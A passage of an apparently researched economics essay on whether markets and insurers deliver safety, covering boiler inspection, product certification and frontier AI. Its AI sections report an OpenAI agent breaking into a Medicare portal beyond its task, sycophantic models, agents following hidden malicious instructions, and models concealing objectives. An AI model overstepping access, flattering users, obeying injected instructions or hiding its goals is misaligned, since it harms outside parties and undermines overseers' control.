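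The Texas results partly address the fear of losing useful producers, because the firms with the worst records left and larger firms took over most of the production. But the results don't show how many careful small producers also left because no bond seller would cover them. They are even less useful for predicting what would happen in New Mexico, where the proposed bond for a single idle well was 60 times the amount per well that a Texas firm with ten wells had to post.

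## Steam boilers and privately bought inspection and insurance

In the nineteenth century, some British and American factory owners paid private companies to inspect and insure their steam boilers decades before any effective law required it. They did so voluntarily, unlike the Texas oil producers, who bought their bonds because the state required them to.

### Why owners could not judge a boiler

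Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked at more than 10 pounds of pressure per square inch and seldom exploded. Engineers then began to use pressures above 30 pounds. Recorded explosions in Britain rose from two in 1800–09 to 483 in 1860–69, according to Bartrip (1980), in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, though part of the increase came from better records and the spread of steam power. In the United States, a boiler exploded almost every four days in the 1850s, according to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now called HSB. In its history of the business, the company writes that factory owners expected to lose a worker or two this way.

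Owners had some reason to prevent explosions, which could wreck their factories. But corrosion thinned the plates from the inside, and the seams where plates overlapped could crack. According to Farm Collector, a magazine for people who restore old machinery, these cracks are invisible and most pressure tests miss them. Owners also depended on boiler attendants, some of whom put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. In 1859, a British factory inspector doubted that one engine man in ten understood the pressure he was working at. The inspector also knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

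People also learned little from the explosions. Marten (1872) listed 1,046 of them in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* and could not assign a cause to 397. The rest divided fairly evenly between wear and corrosion, excessive pressure, faulty construction, collapsed internal tubes and lack of water. Coroners' juries usually returned a verdict of accidental death. In 1866 one jury still believed that steam could break down into explosive gases, although the boiler had apparently been weak around its manhole. Marten, chief engineer of a boiler insurance company, thought that boilers more often wore away until they could not bear their ordinary pressure. A competent inspector had a good chance of noticing such wear in time.

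Much of the harm from boiler explosions fell on workers and neighbours. British courts rejected most claims by injured workers, for example when a fellow employee had caused the accident. A boiler-maker told a parliamentary committee in 1871 that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". So even an owner who understood the danger had reason to spend too little on preventing it.

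### Inspection sold with insurance

In January 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and 271 steam users founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings (£1.50) a year for each boiler. In return, the association's inspectors examined the boilers regularly and reported any faults. Fairbairn wanted to make steam safer and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

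The association lost nothing if a boiler it had inspected exploded, and some owners did not join because it offered no insurance. In 1859 a rival Manchester company began to sell insurance together with inspection. The association objected that insurance would make owners careless, a problem economists now call moral hazard. But it was losing so much business that in 1864 it began to guarantee the boilers it inspected, which was effectively insurance.

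The Hartford company brought combined boiler inspection and insurance to the United States in 1866. In an early example given in Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (1916), a plant paid $40 a year to insure two boilers for $4,000 in all. By 1916, boiler insurers spent about half of their premiums on inspection.

An insurer has a reason to inspect well, because once it has collected the premium, every explosion it prevents saves it money. It also sees far more boilers than any owner does, so it can learn which defects matter.

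An insurer has more reason to inspect a boiler when the policy is larger. Bartrip reports that British owners often insured a boiler for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection, and that the insurer sometimes didn't think the inspection worth doing. By rough arithmetic, this was probably because the expected claims were so small. Britain had an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers in 1870, and about 48 recorded explosions a year in the 1860s, or one for every 2,000 to 4,000 boilers. At one in 2,000, expected claims on a £100 policy would be a shilling a year. If an inspection cost about 30 shillings, as the Manchester subscription suggests, it would pay for itself through lower claims only on a policy of £3,000 or more, even if it prevented every explosion. For comparison, an explosion at Batley that killed 16 people did about £3,000 of damage.

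The records missed some explosions, and a neglected boiler was more dangerous than average, so inspection would sometimes have paid for itself on smaller policies. Still, customers who wanted the inspection itself must have paid much of its cost. Fitch wrote that a manufacturer gained more from preventing an explosion than from being compensated for one.

Insurers later had more at stake. Until shortly before 1916, the usual limit was about $5,000 a boiler. By 1916, policies of several hundred thousand dollars, covering deaths and injuries as well as property, were no longer unusual. New state laws on liability and workers' compensation contributed to this change, so insurers' incentive to inspect by then came partly from the law.

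### How many explosions inspection prevented

Inspectors found 1,685,920 defects between 1906 and 1915 and classed 184,240 of them as dangerous, according to figures that Fitch took from Hartford's journal. In 1915 alone they found 1,489 overloaded safety valves. Some of the defective boilers would presumably have exploded without inspection, but we can't tell how many from a count of defects.

A better test would compare explosion rates for insured and uninsured boilers. Fitch provides a rough comparison. Railway locomotives, whose boilers were mostly uninsured, had an exceptionally bad record, but their boilers also worked under harsher conditions than factory boilers. Locomotive boiler explosions became noticeably rarer after federal regulators took control of the boilers' design, construction and inspection, although Fitch had only a year or two of figures.

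The British inspection companies had good safety records, but they also had unusually careful customers, as a witness told the parliamentary committee in 1870. Suppose one in 6,000 boilers with careful owners explodes each year, compared with one in 2,000 of the rest, and all the careful owners and none of the others buy insurance. Insured boilers would then explode a third as often as uninsured ones even if inspection prevented no explosions.

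Insurers also dropped bad boilers. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company said the company could refuse to renew the policy on a boiler that failed inspection but could not condemn the boiler. He knew of rejected boilers that had stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous consequences. Any comparison of insured and uninsured boilers would count explosions of these boilers against the uninsured group.

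National totals avoid both problems, since they include every recorded explosion whoever owned the boiler. These are Bartrip's figures for Britain, as yearly averages:

| Period | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1840–49 | 10 | 21 |
| 1850–59 | 25 | 49 |
| 1860–69 | 48 | 71 |
| 1878–85 | 41 | 41 |

Deaths fell by about two-fifths between the last two periods, while the use of steam grew quickly. Private inspection can hardly explain all of this fall. Fewer than 20,000 boilers were under inspection in 1870, at most a fifth of the total. If those boilers would otherwise have been as dangerous as the rest, even perfect inspection could have prevented no more than a fifth of explosions. Coverage may have grown afterwards, but boilers were also improving, as makers replaced wrought iron with stronger mild steel and riveted the plates by machine. Bartrip concludes that private inspection never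 brought explosions under control, mainly because owners could refuse it.

In the United States, 170 boiler explosions killed 259 people in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881). Of the explosions, 47 were at sawmills and other woodworking plants, where Fitch thought boilers received relatively poor care. There were 198 explosions in 1887, about the same as the ten-year average reported in *Steam*, a handbook from the boiler-maker Babcock & Wilcox. Since the country had more boilers every year, each one was probably becoming safer, but two decades of private inspection had not reduced the number of explosions.

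### From private standards to state laws

In Britain, private inspectors helped to delay regulation. When three members of Parliament proposed government inspection in 1869, a boiler insurance company sent its directors to London to lobby against the bill, which soon failed. The parliamentary committee that then studied the question rejected compulsory inspection, and its chairman belonged to the Manchester association's governing committee. An Act of 1882 required owners to report explosions and allowed officials to investigate them, but did not require boiler inspections. Parliament made regular examination of factory boilers compulsory in 1901.

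Many American states had boiler laws by 1869, but *Boiler Explosions*, published in Scientific American that year, described the supervision as so poor that it amounted to almost nothing. By contrast, a federal law had required a yearly inspection and pressure test for passenger steamboats since 1852. A letter in Scientific American credited that law with making explosions rare, though steamboat travel had already been getting safer per mile before the law.

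Private standards for factory boilers came before government rules. Hartford's specifications for building and maintaining boilers became the industry standard, according to HSB's *The Company*, which is not a neutral source. In 1905 a boiler explosion and fire at Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted rules for boiler construction in 1907, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915, and states gradually wrote that code into law.

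Most American states and cities now require periodic inspection, but private insurers still do much of it. Cincinnati Financial, an insurance company, says insurers' employees carry out the required inspections, usually at no extra charge, while public authorities keep the results and issue the certificates. This arrangement deals with the main weakness of the voluntary system, because careless owners can no longer opt out of inspection or keep running a boiler that an insurer has rejected.

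### Underwriters Laboratories and the PIP implants

Insurers used a similar approach when electricity created new fire hazards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recounts that property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894, which sets safety standards and tests products against them. Insurers also formed the National Fire Protection Association, which wrote fire and electrical codes that public authorities later adopted.

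Insurers no longer fund UL. Its income comes from the manufacturers whose products it tests and allows to carry its mark. Its main reason to be honest is that a false certificate earns one fee but puts the fees from all its other clients at risk. Klein and Leffler gave this kind of reason for any seller with a reputation to be honest. UL also makes unannounced visits to factories to check that the goods on the production line match the sample it tested.

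Although household shoppers seldom look for the UL mark, building inspectors, insurers and large retailers do. They deal with many products, so it is worth their time to learn which marks to trust. Federal rules also require an approved laboratory to certify much of the electrical equipment in American workplaces, so regulation creates part of the demand for UL's services.

A certifier with a reputation to lose can still fail badly. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. European law required PIP to get a certificate from an approved body before selling them, and PIP chose and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times, always by appointment, and never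 examined the implants or the business records. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits. French health inspectors discovered the silicone in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures, and PIP closed that year.

The European Union's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices unless they had evidence that something was wrong. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found the company negligent in 2021. New European rules have since made unannounced visits compulsory.

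PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, so the case doesn't show that the firm sold its approval. But TÜV Rheinland had less incentive to inspect carefully than a boiler insurer did. PIP needed the certificate to satisfy the law, even if patients had never heard of the firm that issued it. And TÜV Rheinland had not promised to pay if an implant ruptured, whereas Hartford would have to pay if its inspectors wrongly passed an insured boiler and it exploded.

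### The debate over insurers as private regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments can. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, and they compete for customers. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win business. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they add that a discount lets each customer decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, while a government rule usually applies to everyone. They cite car insurers, which test how well cars withstand crashes and often take 20% off the premium for a device that helps police find a stolen car.

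Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that this was overstated. They argue that insurance makes people less careful, and that most of what insurers do only limits the resulting harm. Suppose that ten in every 20,000 boilers would explode each year if nobody had insurance. Insurance without inspection raises the number to 14, and inspection then reduces it to 11. Many of the success stories include only the three explosions that the insurer prevented, even though there is still one more than there would have been without insurance.

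They also doubt that competition helps as much as Ben-Shahar and Logue suppose. An insurer that spends money making a factory safer may lose the customer to a rival that charges less because it spent nothing. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, go further and argue that the industry as a whole needs risk to continue, even though each insurer gains by reducing its own customers' risks. British boiler insurers did oppose compulsory government inspection, but the National Boiler company also asked the government to urge every owner to use private inspectors. It seems to have opposed government inspection more to avoid losing business to officials than to preserve the risk of explosions.

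Both objections are weaker for boilers than for many other risks. Insured owners still had reason to be careful, because an explosion could cost them more than the policy paid. Until 1883, Hartford was the only American company selling this insurance, so no rival could take customers whose boilers Hartford had made safer.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reviews the evidence on both sides and finds that specialised insurers are good at reducing losses, which even the sceptics accept. (Trout works for a company that insures AI systems.) Most of the best-known successes involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. American Nuclear Insurers is a modern counterpart to Hartford. It covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants, and bases premiums partly on what they find.

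Trout also points out that a liability insurer can save money without preventing any harm, by helping its customers avoid blame. Some cyber insurers, for example, hire lawyers who keep damaging findings hidden. The early boiler insurers could not save money this way because they covered the owner's own property, so after an explosion only the amount of the payout was left to settle.

Boilers were also unusually well suited to insurance. They exploded often enough for insurers to learn which types and uses were most dangerous, and engineers understood most of the causes well enough to look for them. The harm was immediate, so an insurer could raise the premium or drop the customer at the next renewal. Insurers of asbestos companies, by contrast, received claims decades after the exposure, when a higher premium could no longer protect anyone.

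The damage from one explosion was also limited. Even the Brockton disaster destroyed only about $250,000 of property. Insurers tend to withdraw when a risk is both new and potentially ruinous. They offered no cover for the first nuclear power plants, and affordable terrorism insurance disappeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In both cases, governments had to intervene before insurers would offer cover. Fitch thought the worst boiler disasters were as hard to predict as earthquakes, and that the wisest response was to pay for the best possible inspection.

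## Frontier AI and what buyers can see, trace and punish

A boiler inspector could measure how far a plate had worn and judge whether it would hold. Buyers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have no such measurement for most of the dangers they might care about. The models are neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from large amounts of data, and even their developers can't reliably predict when they will fail.

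Buyers include consumers who use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, businesses that pay for access for their staff, and application developers who build their own products on a model. These developers either send requests to the model company's computers or download the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model themselves.

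### Wrong answers

The most familiar fault is that models sometimes confidently state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. A user who knows the subject will notice, but someone who asked because they didn't know often won't, so it can be an experience quality for one buyer and a credence quality for another.

Independent testers can count these mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) asks models factual questions about business, law, health, software and other subjects. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, which includes those it answered partially or not at all. A model that gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines to answer 20 has a hallucination rate of 50%, although it gave false answers to only a fifth of the questions.

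In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis changed its questions in October, so the Google and OpenAI figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very wide.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon was more reliable as measured by net score, which in effect subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Gemini scored 54. Claude scored 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong.

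When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that earlier tests had encouraged hallucination because they did not penalize wrong answers and so rewarded developers whose models always guessed. If that is right, developers respond to what testers measure, much as Los Angeles restaurants responded to the grades in their windows.

Companies' own figures are harder to use. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of OpenAI's web page announcing Astra. The hallucination rate on OpenAI's internal test was 4.2% in the early copies, 2% a few hours later and 4.2% again by the next day. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that its corrections gave the best estimate. An outside expert on such tests was not surprised by late changes.

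The gap between OpenAI's 4.2% and Artificial Analysis' 51% is a bigger problem for a buyer. The two tests probably measure different things, but two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document on the model included almost no details about the internal test, not even the number of questions.

A model's good score on one test may also be a poor guide to how well it performs in another use. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on research that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the American midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Microsoft's Copilot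 on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Yet Anthropic's models came second and third on Artificial Analysis' net score.

Part of the explanation may be that buyers of the same model don't all get the same product. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the ordinary website.

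Consumers rarely see any of these figures when they ask a model a question, whereas diners saw the grade on their way in. Businesses and application developers are better placed because they can try several models on their own work before choosing one and keep checking afterwards.

Users sometimes notice a fault without help. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas.

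### Dangers that tests and documents miss

A buyer's own tests work only for faults that are fairly common. A company that tries a model on 1,000 tasks and sees no serious failure can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three in 1,000. If it then runs ten million tasks, it could still see about 30,000 failures. Deliberate misuse is even harder to test for, because the buyer would have to anticipate what an attacker might try.

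Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then working at OpenAI, wrote in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that consumers could not judge a complex model's safety directly, just as they could not judge the safety of aviation software. Buyers could learn from failures, but that is a bad plan if a failure might be catastrophic or irreversible. The three also wrote that developers might misjudge the risk, and a seller that underestimates the risk of its own product will underinvest in safety even if buyers would pay for it.

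Buyers must rely on what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New questions and newly included companies may explain some of the drop, but Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and some companies stopped publishing facts they had published before.

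Most companies reported tests of their models' abilities and risks but often said little about their methods. Only some let outsiders test a model before release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, and training a model on test questions inflates its scores.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed much more. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14. One possible reason is that business customers ask harder questions than consumers do, though Wan and colleagues found that scores depended heavily on how much effort a company put into its report. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. The researchers infer that large developers want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one.

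Buyers evidently don't assume the worst of an AI company that withholds information, just as diners didn't when Los Angeles restaurants could choose not to display a B hygiene grade. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is weakest.

Downloadable weights let outsiders test a model as much as they like, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that releasing weights doesn't guarantee information about risk assessment or how people use the model.

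The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to create reputational pressure directly. In July, an expert panel graded nine companies on their safety practices. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, where an A is worth 4), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes, these grades don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

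Buyers, especially businesses that run their own trials, can therefore observe common mistakes reasonably well on tasks that somebody has tested. Buyers of every kind are poor at observing rare or hidden dangers, and sellers probably are too.

### Tracing a harm to the company responsible

Suppose an online pharmacy builds a customer assistant on another company's model, and the assistant tells a customer to take the wrong dose. The customer knows only the pharmacy's name, but the mistake might come from the model, the pharmacy's instructions to it, an outdated leaflet the assistant looked up, or something the customer forgot to mention.

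A full log would make it possible to tell most of these explanations apart, but it would have to include the customer's words, the pharmacy's instructions, the leaflet, the exact version of the model and the reply. The pharmacy holds some of this and the model's developer may hold the rest, while the customer may have only a screenshot. Asking the assistant the same question again proves little, because a model can answer differently each time and the developer may have updated it since.

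If the pharmacy downloaded the weights and runs the model itself, the developer has no log and may not know that the pharmacy is a user. Somebody may also have retrained the model and removed its safeguards. Downloaded weights do help an investigator in one way. The file stays the same, so anyone with a copy can test the version that gave the answer.

AI-written text is harder to trace once it leaves the conversation. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every American county. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri. The chatbots' errors often came from web pages that appeared to be written with AI. A misled voter could identify the chatbot and perhaps the website, but would have little chance of identifying the model used to write the page.

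Courts have begun to consider which companies in the chain are responsible for harm to young users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed technology to the app. Google said it had no part in designing or managing the product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed, including product-liability claims about the app's design and the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided how to divide responsibility between the companies.

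The case is simpler when a consumer talks directly to a developer's own chatbot. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking over months of conversations and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied that it caused his death. It said he had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

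Both sides in the Raine case rely on the same saved conversations. These show which company made the chatbot and what it said, which is more than most DES victims could prove, but they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

US states have sued as well. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI, accusing it of misleading the public about how safe its app was for children. Consumer-protection cases like this depend less on what caused one person's injury, because they concern what a company told its customers. All these cases are ways to hold companies liable, but they also inform buyers, since the complaints quote conversations that the public would otherwise never have read.

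Harm is therefore easy to trace when it occurs in a conversation with a named chatbot and the log survives. It is harder to trace in applications built on a model, because the user can blame only the application's builder, though the builder usually knows which model it used. Harm from modified copies of downloaded models, or from AI-written text of unknown origin, may be impossible to trace.

### Whether customers leave over safety

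AI companies depend on repeat business as much as any seller. Consumers pay by the month, and application developers usually pay for each request, so they can reduce their spending immediately. But a developer who switches must rewrite instructions tuned for one model and repeat its tests, and a consumer may lose saved conversations.

Customers do switch AI suppliers, but there is little evidence that they do so because of safety. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on models through developer interfaces fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 32%. Anthropic also gets the best safety ratings, but Menlo attributed much of the change to how well Anthropic's models wrote code. Only 11% of the businesses it surveyed had changed supplier in the previous year, and most of the rest had moved to a newer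 model from their existing supplier.

Prices don't settle the matter either. Astra cost about 60% more per task than Sol at the highest setting, according to Artificial Analysis, and hallucinated about half as much. But Astra was also more capable in other ways, so nobody can say how much of the extra price was for reliability. Trout notes more generally that safety spending is hard to separate from improvements in quality. A coding assistant that deletes the wrong files is both dangerous and useless, and a company that fixes it will gain customers whatever its motive.

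Business customers have obtained some protection through contracts. Starting in 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promised to defend certain customers against copyright claims over what their models produced. These promises work as warranties, and sellers evidently thought they would win business. But they cover a legal risk that corporate lawyers already understood, not losses caused by wrong answers.

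Buyers have also chosen cheaper models despite warnings. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported on its tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that software agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. It also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. In October Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on a model from Alibaba, which he described as good, fast and cheap.

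These choices may be sensible. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own computers keeps its data to itself, and a simple customer-service tool may give an attacker little to gain. Downloads are a poor measure of serious use, but they show that a published security weakness did not stop a cheap model from spreading.

Consumers' preferences can work against safety. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users missed the older model's warmth that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. GPT-4o was also the model in the Raine case, and the lawsuit blamed a feature close to the warmth that users missed.

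The airline and recall studies could use share prices to look for a reputational penalty. Researchers can't yet do this for OpenAI because it has no traded shares, though Forlini mentions a possible stock-market listing in 2027. Sales figures would be little better, because an industry growing this fast can lose many customers after a scandal and still have more than before.

### How a race reduces the value of future custom

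In Klein and Leffler's model, a seller stays honest because it would lose a yearly premium for ever. That threat is weaker if the seller may soon lose its customers anyway. The following extension of the model is an illustration and not theirs. Let *h* be the chance each year that a rival's better product takes the seller's customers, however honest it has been. The later premiums are then worth *m*(1 − *h*)/(*r* + *h*) today instead of *m*/*r*, so the premium that deters a seller from leaving out the $6 guard is

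*m* ≥ 6(*r* + *h*)/(1 − *h*).

At 10% interest, the required premium is $0.60 if *h* is zero, $2.25 if it is 20% and $7.20 if it is 50%. Buyers value the guard at only $4 more than it costs, so the market can no longer supply it once *h* passes 34%. Easy switching lets customers punish a careless seller quickly, but it also leaves a careful seller with fewer future sales to protect.

Safety work can also delay a release. Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that if coming first is worth more than coming second, each company has a reason to cut safety work to gain time. When one does, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. All of them end up about where they started in the race, but with more dangerous products.

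They asked why drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't do the same. They answered that regulation, liability and customers together already make drug companies pay for much of the harm from an unsafe drug. On this view, competition is harmful only where those pressures are weak, and they thought all three were weaker for AI.

They also considered sudden or very fast progress. A system years ahead of its rivals might be worth building whatever customers thought of it, since the owner could use it to undermine competitors or seize resources. Development would then resemble a game that companies play only once, and customers' threats to stop buying next year would have little effect.

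*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this formally. Firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms together put more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

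A much simpler game with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the first firm to build AGI gains $100 billion unless it causes a catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs every firm $500 billion, whoever caused it. A careful winner has a 15% chance of causing one and a fast winner 20%. A fast firm is twice as likely to win as a careful one. Two careful firms each have an even chance of winning, so each can expect 0.5 × 85% × $100 billion, or $42.5 billion, minus 15% × $500 billion, or $75 billion. That is a loss of $32.5 billion. The other results, in billions of dollars, follow in the same way:

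| Situation | Each of two firms | Each of five firms |
|---|---|---|
| All are careful | −32.5 | −58.0 |
| One firm switches to fast (result for that firm) | −38.3 | −56.7 |
| All are fast | −60.0 | −84.0 |

With two firms, going fast raises a firm's chance of winning from a half to two-thirds. That 33% increase is too small to outweigh the extra danger, so neither firm gains by abandoning care. With five firms, going fast raises the chance from a fifth to a third, a 67% increase, which is enough to outweigh the danger. Each firm therefore goes fast, and all end up worse off than if they had stayed careful.

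The paper's most striking result is that once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In the example, a careful winner expects to gain $10 billion and a fast one expects to lose $20 billion. But a firm that drops out while the other four race still expects to lose $100 billion from the risk they create, while a firm that stays in expects to lose $84 billion. Dziuda gives the same reason for staying in the race in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work.

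Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it increases the danger only when the number of firms is above the critical number. With fewer firms, extra resources can make the race safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Proposals to limit every developer's computing power could therefore make such a race more dangerous.

In the model, a firm can also slow its rivals by committing to caution. In the two-firm example, if both are racing and one binds itself to be careful, the other does better by being careful too. With five firms in the example, a single commitment isn't enough. In practice, rivals also have to believe the commitment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or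 dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A rival that has seen this has little reason to slow down because of another pledge.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models conditions under which firms deploy AGI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. It finds that liability can deter unsafe deployment if lawmakers design it well. Askell and colleagues were less optimistic, doubting that courts could hold a company liable for a catastrophic accident whose damages might exceed everything the company owned.

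All of this depends on a large prize for coming first. Askell and colleagues conceded that the prize may not exist, since companies that arrive later can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. They also thought companies might compete indefinitely to stay ahead. In that case customers would keep their influence as long as they kept buying, though each company would still be under pressure to move quickly.

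For now, AI companies earn their money by selling products, and the prospect of repeat purchases gives them good reason to fix faults that annoy or embarrass their customers. There is little sign that it rewards them for preventing dangers customers have never encountered, and future customers matter less to a company as the reward for being first grows. Trout similarly argues that fierce competition should produce a good deal of safety against many kinds of accident, but he finds that the leading firms neglect spending on research into catastrophic risks, and he cites reports that some have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

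## Frontier AI, delayed harm, harm to outsiders and damages beyond a firm's means

Buyers of AI models react to faults they experience themselves. They are less able to react to a fault that stays hidden for months, and have less reason to react to one that hurts somebody else. A court could still make the developer pay, but it can't collect more than the developer has. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers and websites) intruded on organisations that had bought nothing from the agents' developers. The known damage was small, but in two of the cases the developer took more than 80 days to tell the people affected.

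### Faults that outlast the model

Common faults in a chatbot show sooner, and the seller can fix them faster, than faults in almost any other product. Users could see the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update in ordinary conversation. Because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers, the company could withdraw the update for everyone within days, whereas a carmaker with a bad brake would have had to recall every car.

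Rare faults are harder to detect. Researchers have shown that a model can have harmful behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances and that ordinary tests miss. Those circumstances may not arise until thousands of businesses have built the model into their work or its developer has replaced it.

A defect may also outlast the model it began in. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. The company told investors that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, and that a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend could introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. Anthropic added that its ability to measure such behaviour may decline because its models have become better at concealing their objectives.

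The delay doesn't have to be as long as it was for asbestos disease to cause trouble. In Klein and Leffler's model, slow discovery raises the premium that keeps a seller honest, and so does the chance that a rival will take its customers anyway. Each makes the other worse. In the following extension, which is again an illustration and not theirs, *T* is the number of years until buyers discover that a seller left out the $6 guard, *h* is the yearly chance of losing them to a better product, and *r* is the interest rate:

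*m* ≥ 6 × {[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *h*)]^*T* − 1}

At 10% interest and with no danger from rivals, a two-year delay requires a premium of $1.26 per tool. Buyers would still gain, since the guard is worth $4 more to them than it costs. If the danger from rivals, *h*, is 20%, the same delay requires a premium of $5.34, which is more than the $4 gain, so the market no longer supplies the guard. An industry where the best product changes every few months can therefore tolerate much less delay than a settled one. Frontier AI meets the latency condition for everyday mistakes but probably not for hidden defects.

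### The Medicare portal and the false police tip

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, the agent hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath using emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

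The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff didn't notice the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

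OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. If so, the main victims were Services Australia, whose staff had to investigate and secure the portal, and the taxpayers who fund it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI does not seem to have paid a fine or compensation, so the known consequences for the company were mainly political.

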